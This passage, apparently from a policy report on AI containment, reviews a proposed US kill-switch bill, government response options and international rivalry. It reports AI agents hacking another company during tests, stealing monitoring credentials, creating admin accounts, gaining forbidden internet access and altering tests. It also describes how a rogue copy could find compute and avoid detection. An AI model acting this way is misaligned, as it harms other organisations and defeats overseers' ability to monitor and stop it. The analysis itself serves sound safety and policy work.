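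The bill does not mention halting training, cancelling stolen credentials or keeping an inventory of copies, all of which mattered in July. It does not require drills either, although the department could perhaps add these requirements through its rules. The binding rules would be due after 90 days, three months before the department must publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down.

A "covered incident" would allow the government to intervene. The bill lists four kinds:

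- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions, and getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

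Only the second kind requires harm. The fourth is extremely broad, because a coding agent that alters a test instead of fixing the program is also pursuing an unintended goal. None of the four applies during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which people deliberately look for a system's faults.

Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a response proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then have to verify this, for example by inspecting the site.

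The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

Breaking the general rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, a company that only just met the revenue test would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days. A much larger company might find it cheaper to pay for a while than to obey, though the department could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

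Under the bill, the department could order a shutdown only after a finding that an incident "has occurred", so a forecast would not be enough. The bill probably would not have authorised the June order, because Fable 5 had answered a user's cleverly worded request and no covered incident had taken place. But the bill would not stop Commerce from using export controls again.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, someone will have to reintroduce it. Its prospects in the House may then improve, because Democrats will control the chamber and have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post there.

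### Would it have applied in July?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the bill's exception for testing may exclude the incident. Broadband Breakfast notes this and adds that one of the models was not yet available to anyone outside OpenAI. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta also happened during tests. On August 6 Lieu cited such "unauthorized hacks of other companies" as a reason to pass the bill quickly, yet the bill might not cover any of them.

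A court could read the exception more narrowly. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's production servers were not part of OpenAI's test environment. On this reading, the exception would stop applying once the agents left the test environment. However, the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exception still applied under that phrase.

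If the exception did not apply, the four triggers would probably have worked out as follows:

| Trigger | Events in July | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a shutdown | The runs ended when staff stopped them | Probably not |
| 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Stolen credentials and code, no known deaths | Almost certainly not |
| Concealment from monitoring | Agents obtained the monitoring tool's credentials on July 19 | Unclear |
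| An unintended goal | Agents broke into another company to learn about the test's scoring | Yes, by July 11 |

The reporting deadline would have depended on when OpenAI became "aware". If it became aware on July 20, when it linked its agents to the attack, the report would have been due on August 4. By then OpenAI had stopped every copy it knew of, so a government order would have added little. If it became aware on June 27, when responders saw agents using the package service to get into the network, the report would have been due on July 12, a day after the attack began.

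The exception is less likely to apply to the events in May than to the attack itself, because they began during training, which is not obviously "structured testing". Around May 26, an internal team saw that agents had forbidden internet access. If that counted as a covered incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by about June 10, a month before the attack. But the bill may not apply to a model still in training, and probably no one at OpenAI would have thought the discovery worth reporting to Washington.

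The bill's inspections might have been more useful than its orders. An outside inspector who checked OpenAI's shutdown might have found the overlooked snapshot before July 29.

The testing exception has a reasonable purpose, since developers would be reluctant to provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory if they had to report each success to the government. Congress could keep that protection and still cover these incidents by ending the exception as soon as a system affects computers or people outside the test.

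### Objections to a federal switch

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that proposals for kill switches don't make clear who would use the switch, what it would shut off, and when that would be justified. Lieu and Moran's bill is clear about who would use the switch and partly clear about what it would shut off. It is weakest on when a shutdown would be justified, because "an unintended goal" could describe a catastrophe or an ordinary software fault.

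Yearly rulemaking may not fix this. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would decide which incidents the bill covers, but the draft requires the department to update only the definitions of companies and technology. Congress would do better to narrow the fourth trigger, for instance by requiring serious harm or a credible risk of it.

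The June export order added to suspicions that officials could use a shutdown power to punish a company. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as vindication. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

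The bill offers more protection than a confidential letter. It lists grounds for an order, requires a report to Congress, and lets judges review the decision. But the Secretary who issues an order also hears the first appeal, the court has no deadline, and the order never expires. An order that lapsed after a week or two unless a judge renewed it would still let the government act quickly and would be much harder to abuse.

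**False alarms.** Anthropic said the June order had recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people because of a narrow jailbreak. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government will now have a kill switch for American laboratories whenever someone finds a vulnerability. Graduated orders are a good answer, since officials could restrict one ability or a few accounts while they investigate. But the bill requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure only when it writes the rules. The department should also have to consider that risk before it issues an order.

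CISA is the wrong agency to write the rules. McKay (2026) reports in *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* that it has lost roughly a third of its workforce under President Trump and has cut back its help to infrastructure operators. It would have 90 days to write them, and the draft provides no money for the job.

The alternatives to CISA have gaps too. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models and examined Fable 5's safeguards in June, but it has less experience than CISA with power grids and water systems, where a badly planned shutdown could do the most damage. The bill's requirement to consult Commerce therefore makes some sense, but consultation will not help much if CISA has too few people to act on the advice.

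In *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, O'Grady (2026) calls mandatory switches a backdoor that would endanger critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s encryption device designed to give the US government access to the keys. The comparison is only partly fair, because the bill leaves the switch with the company and gives the government no direct connection to it. But the company still has to protect its shutdown controls, and the bill sets no security standard for them.

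Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen also oppose mandatory switches, in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). They describe a rogue AI that attacks air traffic control and locks out its operators by changing the passwords on its own servers, and dismiss such scenarios as science fiction that makes for bad policy. The scenario as a whole is still fictional, but agents at OpenAI did create an administrator account for themselves. A switch with its own network and logins should still work after such a lockout.

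### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a survey in which 24 US experts rated 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds. Even before the events of 2026, the experts thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years, and they judged most of the measures less feasible by the end of the survey than at the start. They favoured voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks, and rated mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions lowest.

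The experts gave these answers in January and February 2025, more than a year before Commerce shut off Fable 5. They were judging ways to prevent a catastrophe, and a measure that works for that may not help once a catastrophe has begun. Nobody can rely on voluntary cooperation from a company that disputes there is an emergency, as Anthropic did in June.

The White House has nevertheless relied mainly on voluntary agreements. On June 2, ten days before the Commerce order, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government test their models' hacking abilities up to 30 days before a wider release. On August 4 officials discussed a framework for these reviews with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia (SiliconANGLE, *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner complained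 that outsiders could not tell which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

Secrecy makes it hard to judge whether the government treats companies equally, which was a central complaint about the June order. A Semafor columnist offers a less sinister explanation for the secrecy, which is that officials have not yet worked out much of a method. Either way, a review before release would not have caught the research model behind most of the July attack, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

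A second executive order and a non-binding accord with the industry followed on September 29 (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). On December 3 the chairs of the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's central goals. Companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The auditors could check in advance whether a company can shut its models down, a check the Kill Switch Act would not require. But because the accord is not binding, a company that missed the deadline would not be breaking the law.

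Congress may choose a different course in 2027. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies and propose new rules, while Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing the laws it already has. Another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would as introduced stop states from adding their own duties on incident reporting and outside audits. If that version passed, it might override California's and New York's reporting deadlines. One of the bill's sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that are stricter than the federal rules.

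### China's emergency plan

China built on its existing disaster system in February 2025, when it issued a revised national emergency plan that names AI safety among the risks authorities should prepare for. The system sorts most incidents into four grades of severity, and the grade largely determines which level of government takes charge. An official facing an AI emergency would therefore have an established chain of command, whereas US officials in June had to adapt an export law.

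It is much less clear how Chinese officials would recognise such an emergency. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a 2025 paper, divides China's emergency management into four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. It finds that concrete mechanisms for the first two were still being developed for AI. It suggests borrowing from the safety policies of leading AI developers, which tie tests for dangerous abilities to measures prepared in advance. Those policies would give Chinese officials a starting point, but RAND found that the developers had not agreed on when to declare an emergency either.

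## What could be done if copies had spread beyond their owner's computers?

A government's order to a company to stop a dangerous model works only while the company controls the computers running the model. OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they were running on its own machines. If copies of a dangerous model were running on strangers' computers, officials might not know who could shut them down.

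Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, although some weights had leaked. Plans for dealing with a dangerous model that has spread are therefore based on estimates and exercises rather than experience.

### What a copy needs

A model can run only on chips with enough memory to hold it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, so Barnett's claim in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a frontier model needs only a few graphics processors is too low for the largest models. Smaller models need much less. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran one model on two Nvidia H100 chips, which rent for $5–8 an hour, and smaller ones on a single older chip for $1–2 an hour.

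At the same price per chip, 64 H100s would cost $160–256 an hour, or about $1.4–2.2 million a year. A state or a large criminal group could afford that. An AI acting alone would have to earn or steal the money, or break into somebody's computers.

Air and colleagues showed in a laboratory that some freely available models can already break into deliberately weak servers and set up working copies of themselves. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers to attack, because few machines on the internet have suitable chips. A model whose weights are secret would also have to get them out of its developer's computers. They add that the UK's AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-copying in its tests, even though models' measured ability to copy themselves rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

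The copy also has to stay hidden. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect a loss of control, suggests looking for unusual cloud bills, cryptocurrency payments and traffic to AI providers. Electricity use is a weaker clue. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), which is about secret training, estimates that 2,000 chips draw 3.3 megawatts. Fewer than a thousand sites use enough power for that to be less than a fifth of their total. But at the same power per chip, 64 chips would draw only about 106 kilowatts, as much as about 80 American homes, and far more buildings could hide that.

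An agent might not need to copy any model weights to spread. It could rent access to a model from commercial providers, which *Signals in the Noise* says is currently possible under a pseudonym, and copy only its instructions, memory and tools. Such an agent could spread more easily than a full model, but the provider could stop it by closing its account if someone identified the account.

### How many places a model could occupy

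The world's stock of AI chips sets a rough upper limit on how many copies could run. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Google holds computing power equivalent to about 5 million H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world's supply, which implies about 20 million worldwide. If each H100 equivalent were one chip, that would be enough for about 310,000 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3. These estimates run to the end of 2025. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* reports that the total has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so the limit may now be around a million copies.

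The real number would be far lower, because other people are using those chips and many of the owners have good security. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025. Others owned the remaining 5.8 million or so units. If a rogue model could take over one in 1,000 of those, it could run about 90 copies of itself at Kimi K3's size, or 2,900 if each copy needed only two chips. The one in 1,000 is a guess, but the comparison suggests that a small dangerous model would be much harder to find than a large one.

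A copy that isn't running can be stored on a portable drive. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, partly because ordinary training already leaves many copies on many machines. Responders could therefore stop every running copy and still not know whether somebody could start another.

### A nuclear pulse

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), considers an AI that has spread around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. This hypothetical AI can act in the physical world and survive without people to maintain its hardware, which is far beyond anything OpenAI's agents could do in July. The paper examines three responses that might work worldwide and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice.

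The first is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion far above the ground. The pulse causes sudden high voltages in wires and circuits below, which may destroy electronics directly and may also bring down the power grid.

The United States saw this effect on July 9, 1962, when it exploded a 1.4-megaton hydrogen bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in the Starfish Prime test. In Hawaii, roughly 1,400 kilometres away, the pulse put out about 300 streetlights and set off burglar alarms. Radiation from the explosion later disabled several satellites. Most of Honolulu's lights stayed on, but the test is only a rough guide to what would happen now, because Hawaii was well outside the area where the pulse was strongest and equipment in 1962 had few of the tiny circuits common today.

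Directly under an explosion, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre wire. But Vermeer estimates that each pulse would be near full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

Many of the AI's computers might survive. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. Barnett notes that some have shielding designed to block it. The power grid is more exposed because long wires pick up more energy. The attack could leave the AI running on backup power in shielded buildings while people lost the electricity, telephones and computers they needed to fight it. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

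Vermeer says nobody can know how well an electromagnetic pulse would work without setting one off, and concludes that it may not be viable. A pulse would do at least as much harm as the most drastic measures in Gruetzemacher's scheme, so only a threat to civilisation could justify it.

### Shutting down the internet

Vermeer's second option would stop copies from spreading further or coordinating with one another. The internet has no central switch, so Vermeer looks at three of its parts.

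The first is routing, the system by which networks tell each other where to send data. If the handful of companies that run the internet's backbone all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably based outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up routes through smaller networks.

The second is the domain name system, which turns a website's name into a numerical address. Nine of the twelve organisations that run its root servers are based in the United States, so this is the easiest of the three for the US government to shut down. Copies of the records on other computers would keep lookups working at first, but most would probably fail after about a day. An AI could use the numerical addresses directly, but few people know them, so a shutdown might hurt people more than the AI.

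The third is the physical network. It includes more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But satellites and private cables would still carry some, and Vermeer thinks disconnecting everything in time would be physically impossible.

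Even a complete internet shutdown would only contain the AI. Copies already on their own chips would keep running, and people would have to find them without the internet. Meanwhile, banks, emergency services, traffic control and many utilities would lose connections they rely on. A shutdown makes more sense if the AI is still spreading quickly and responders already have another way to talk to each other.

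### Sending AI after AI

The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

The hunter AI and the vermin would both have to break into computers and stay there. Vermeer thinks this would be feasible, because a world with such a rogue AI would already have AI that was good at hacking. The harder problem is keeping control of the hunter. Restrictions that make it safe may also make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI, and without them responders might end up with two rogue AIs. The vermin might include a kill switch, but the rogue AI could find the switch and use it to shut them down.

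A much simpler program has already gone wrong in this way. In August 2003, somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch for the flaw both worms exploited. Its traffic disrupted many networks, including that of the US Navy and Marine Corps.

Defenders would probably have far more computing power than a rogue AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025. A rogue model with 100 hidden clusters of 64 chips would have 6,400, less than 0.5% as many. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions on a hunter. The advantage would help less if the rogue AI was hiding instead of fighting, because a hunter has to reach a copy to delete it.

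Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative. The paper also suggests combining all three, starting with the AI tools, then limiting the internet, and using an electromagnetic pulse only as a last resort. However, limiting the internet could undermine the AI tools by cutting them off from copies they had not yet found.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to defeat an AI that has spread worldwide, that countries should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most. This pessimism applies only to the options Vermeer chose, which exclude local measures such as cutting power to a particular data centre. Vermeer says local measures would probably be better when responders can identify specific targets. Countries that had agreed on such measures in advance could use many of them at once.

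### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also run exercises on how officials might handle such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions, held over two months from spring 2025, in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. A facilitator played the national security adviser, and the group had to recommend a course of action to the president.

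Fifty people took part. Seventeen were current or former government officials, some very senior, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of current or former officials, while another had only one.

In the first half, participants learned that a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later, after investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents were spreading through computers worldwide, had taken over factories, and did not communicate with anyone.

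Every group first asked who was behind the attack, because the right response depended on the answer. If it was China, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. These responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

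The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face raised the same question on a tiny scale, because the company did not know whose AI was responsible when it reported the attack to law enforcement. If officials had suspected a foreign government, they might have wasted time on the wrong response.

Participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have taken over, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They did not know which systems were most at risk or whether the government could shut them down selectively. Much of the equipment belongs to private companies, and some comes from abroad, so any plan would need many firms to cooperate.

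According to Smith and colleagues, many participants thought that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible once it had spread that far. They therefore prioritised preparation. They wanted experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI, backups for finance, food and health care, communications that the AI could not have compromised, and a channel to China set up in advance. Some participants favoured telling civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed.

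An exercise like this can't show how likely such a crisis is or whether any of the proposed measures would work, because the designers decided what the AI could do. They also hid the attacker's identity until the second half, so it is not surprising that participants asked about it first. *Responding to the Unknown*, from the US think tank IST, describes another crisis exercise that involved ambiguous intelligence, in this case about a possible loss of control at an AI company. Because the two exercises had similar scripts, agreement between them is weak evidence.

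Exercises are better at exposing gaps in planning. If experienced officials can't name the person who would disconnect a city's compromised vehicles, the government lacks a plan for doing so, even if the scenario is unlikely. Smith and colleagues intend to give future groups some of the tools that earlier groups lacked, such as a quick way to identify the attacker. Comparing the two sets of groups' decisions would better test which preparations help.

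### Limiting the damage

A government that can't expect to remove every copy can still make each one less dangerous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) makes a broader case for this approach, arguing that the United States should give priority to avoiding disaster however AI develops, rather than to winning the race or slowing it down.

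Utilities could keep their most important controls off the internet and make sure staff can run them by hand, as Ukrainian crews did in 2015. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) recommends defensive AI and "analogue-resilience" measures, presumably fallbacks that don't depend on software. Governments, utilities and cloud companies also need a way to talk that shares no equipment with the internet, such as radio. They should exchange contact details in advance and agree then on how to prove their identities, because an AI could imitate a familiar voice.

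Controlling large computing sites would make it harder for copies to find somewhere to run. Since five companies own most of the world's AI computing, agreements with a few firms could deny a rogue model most of the places it might rent. The firms would have to check who their customers are, watch for stolen accounts, and cut off suspicious users quickly. Barnett also wants governments to track existing chips, require new ones to verify their location, and steer small buyers towards cloud services. Barnett proposes this to keep open the option of restraining AI development, but the resulting records would also help responders search for rogue copies.

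These controls can help even if they are incomplete. In an invented example, 1,000 copies are running, every 100 copies produce 20 new ones a week, and responders shut down 30% of the copies each week. The total falls by 10% a week and takes about 66 weeks to reach one. If controls on computing reduce the new copies from 20 to 5, the total falls by 25% a week and reaches one in about 24 weeks. But if the controls don't work and responders find only 15% of the copies each week, the total grows by 5% a week. Even after every running copy has been shut down, a stored copy could start the spread again.

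The strongest objection is that all this may come too late and cover too little. The 2026 attacks on American water systems showed that some utilities still neglect passwords. Utilities that have not fixed this after decades of warnings are unlikely to be ready for a capable AI within a year or two. Location checks built into new chips do not cover the millions of chips already sold. An AI would also look for whatever people had left unprotected, and a well-defended power grid would not stop an AI that used fraud, persuasion or a biological weapon.

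Barnett doubts that controls on running models could ever be complete. If someone publishes a catastrophically dangerous model that fits on a small, unmonitored cluster, stopping people from running it may become effectively impossible. Barnett therefore thinks it would be far easier never to train such a model.

This objection is persuasive about the worst case, in which a very capable AI has already spread widely, but it is a weaker argument against investing in resilience at all. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post, points out that defences which stop a harmful AI would work whether it was acting alone or for a hostile state or company. Responders could therefore use them before knowing who was behind an attack. Many of the same measures also protect against storms and ordinary hackers, so the money would not be wasted if no AI ever escaped. Some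 are also quick to carry out; a water company can disconnect a pump from the internet in an afternoon.

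## How does rivalry between states affect containment?

Removing copies of an AI that had spread across borders would take help from several governments, some of which compete to build the most capable AI. Their competition can weaken containment long before an AI escapes, because one country may steal another's model or rush the tests of its own to keep up.

### Theft and haste

A state that steals a model's weights defeats the developer's containment. The thief decides who may use the copy, which safeguards to keep and what to connect it to. If the developer later finds the model dangerous and shuts down its own copy, the stolen one keeps running. The thief may also know less about the model than the developer does. Someone who had taken only the weights of OpenAI's research model would have had no record of how its agents behaved in training.

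In a memo, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Such campaigns may target know-how or a model's answers as well as its weights. In mid-November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These restrictions limit how many copies of a stolen model a thief could run, but probably wouldn't stop a state from running a few.

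Developers shorten testing when they fear falling behind. A developer that believes it is six months ahead can spend two months on tests and still release its model first. If a rival steals the model or turns out to be only a month behind, the developer loses its lead by running the same tests.

In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences may grow as AI improves. Sarah Kreps worries more about a long period in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got, and suggests that a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Brundage's argument seems stronger on containment, because rivals have little reason to be transparent while they are racing. President Trump said in September that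 he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But competition doesn't rule out caution, since OpenAI held back its largest planned training run in August.

### Secrecy and warnings

Secrecy makes theft harder, but it can also hide an accident from people who need to protect themselves. The Soviet Union announced the 1986 Chernobyl explosion almost three days late, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. An escaped AI would be harder for other countries to detect than fallout. Chatham House points out that private companies hold most of the information about AI failures, and that governments can't coordinate a response to a threat they can't see.

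A warning can be useful to defenders abroad without helping anyone build a similar model. Defenders mainly need to know which systems the agents have reached, how to recognise the agents, which credentials to cancel, and whether the developer has stopped the agents. Sharing this might still reveal that the model exists and how well it can hack. Describing the flaws it used could also help other attackers until the owners fixed those flaws.

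The choice is harder when a model has been stolen. If OpenAI had learned that a foreign state had stolen a copy of its research model, it could have warned that state that the model tended to probe for ways to escape. The warning would have made an escape less likely, but it would also have helped the state use the model.

Secrecy also hinders arms control. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, observe that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to examine a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on ways to tell the two apart, such as distinct hardware. This might reassure rivals about weapons, but they still wouldn't know whether a civilian laboratory had lost control of a model.

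### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that rivalry could restrain the most dangerous projects. Their argument has four steps:

1. A state that races to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control. An uncontrolled AI threatens everyone, and a controlled one could give its owner overwhelming military power.
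2. Rivals will therefore want to stop the project before it succeeds.
3. They can do so, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. They might spoil a training run with a covert cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb a data centre.
4. Each state knows this, so none will dare to make an outright bid for dominance.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the leading AI powers are already in a condition it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect rivals to sabotage its projects. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches nuclear weapons because the other could still strike back.

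The two threats work differently, however. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, and the threat deters even though retaliation would come too late to save the victim. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, and progress inside a laboratory triggers it. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised the comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the case for deterrence does not rest on the nuclear parallel. That is a fair reply, but it means that they can't cite the nuclear record as evidence that MAIM would work.

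One objection is that nobody has said what would provoke an attack. Companies hand research over to AI one task at a time, so there may be no obvious moment when a project becomes intolerable. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to communicate their escalation ladders clearly, so that each side knows which steps would bring which response. They call defining these thresholds a "wicked" problem, one with no purely technical solution.

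Each side also needs to know how far the other has got. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend spying on rival projects and making data centres more transparent, but they also want developers to protect model weights from terrorists and other rogue actors. These aims conflict, because a developer that reached RAND's highest security level would be much harder to spy on. Agreed inspections could give a rival state some information without weakening defences against others, although they would risk exposing secrets, the problem Vaynman and Volpe describe.

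A third objection is that MAIM rewards striking early, especially if developers can disperse or bury their data centres. Let q be the chance that a rival is about to achieve dominance, s the chance that sabotage would stop it, L the loss if it succeeds, and R the expected cost of retaliation. An attack looks worthwhile if

q × s × L > R

Suppose, using invented numbers, that L is 100, R is 10 and s is 50%. A government would then attack once q passed 20%. If the rival started moving its chips to hardened sites, where sabotage would work only 10% of the time, an attack after the move would never be worthwhile. The government would have to strike before the move was complete or give up the option, so a defensive measure could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

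Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building AI infrastructure far from cities, which would reduce the deaths from an attack and perhaps the risk of a wider war. This policy would not stop a state from dispersing its chips. Large sites take years to build and are hard to hide, so rivals would probably notice them, but that would put the rivals under pressure to act.

Experts also disagree about how large L is. James Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a state destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, because nobody could test such an attack realistically and the defender could use decoys and isolated networks. If Fearon is right, losing the race would be less dangerous than Hendrycks and colleagues suppose. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so an unfounded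 fear could still lead to a preventive attack.

Sabotage might even break containment, because a saboteur would be interested in the same credentials, monitoring tools and cluster controls that keep a model confined. If a foreign saboteur had disabled OpenAI's monitoring tool on July 19, the company's agents might have got much further.

### Accidents that look like attacks

Suppose OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese cloud company in July instead of Hugging Face. Chinese investigators would have found stolen credentials and signs of a skilled attack carried out over a weekend, perhaps with a trail back to American computers. The US government could truthfully have denied ordering the attack, but it would have issued the same denial if it had ordered it. The government would not have known at first that an AI was responsible, because OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the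 attack.

A policy of deterrence by sabotage would add to the confusion. If states expect covert attacks on their AI projects, a failed training run or a broken cooling system looks suspicious. Mueller warns that such attacks are hard to trace, which weakens the threat of punishment and increases the risk of punishing the wrong country. Chatham House recommends joint investigations and shared attribution, and cites the dispute over the origins of COVID-19 as an example of what happens when countries can't agree on a cause.

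Other states could also misread emergency measures. A government that disconnected its country's networks to trap a rogue AI might appear to be shielding them before launching a cyberattack, and might also cut the lines it needed to explain itself. A nuclear pulse would be far more dangerous, because other countries' satellites would detect the missiles rising, and military planners have long expected that a nuclear war might begin with a high-altitude explosion to disrupt radar and communications.

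Advance notice would help if it reached the right people. Norway notified Russia weeks before it launched a scientific rocket on January 25, 1995, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and officials activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before it became clear that the rocket was no threat. In an AI emergency, a notice sent over ordinary networks might also warn the AI.

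### Three existing ways to give warning

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Moscow. The two governments opened a direct teletype link the next year. The agreement that established the link reserves it for emergencies but doesn't define an emergency or require either government to send a message. Leaders have still used it in crises, including the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. After Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, in June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow why US aircraft were heading towards the ship. A government about to cut off its networks to contain an AI would need to explain its actions to rivals in much the same way.

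A 1971 agreement between the two countries goes further by requiring each to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Each must also immediately report signs of interference with missile warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war.

States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect safety in another country. The state involved must then tell the IAEA and any country that may be affected "forthwith". Accidents with nuclear weapons are exempt, though states may report them voluntarily.

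Compliance has been mixed. Japan informed the IAEA about Fukushima on the day the accident began, but South Korea complained weeks later that Japan had not warned it before releasing contaminated water into the sea. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that probably came from the southern Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no country has admitted to one. The levels in Europe were too low to be dangerous, so the convention may not have required a report.

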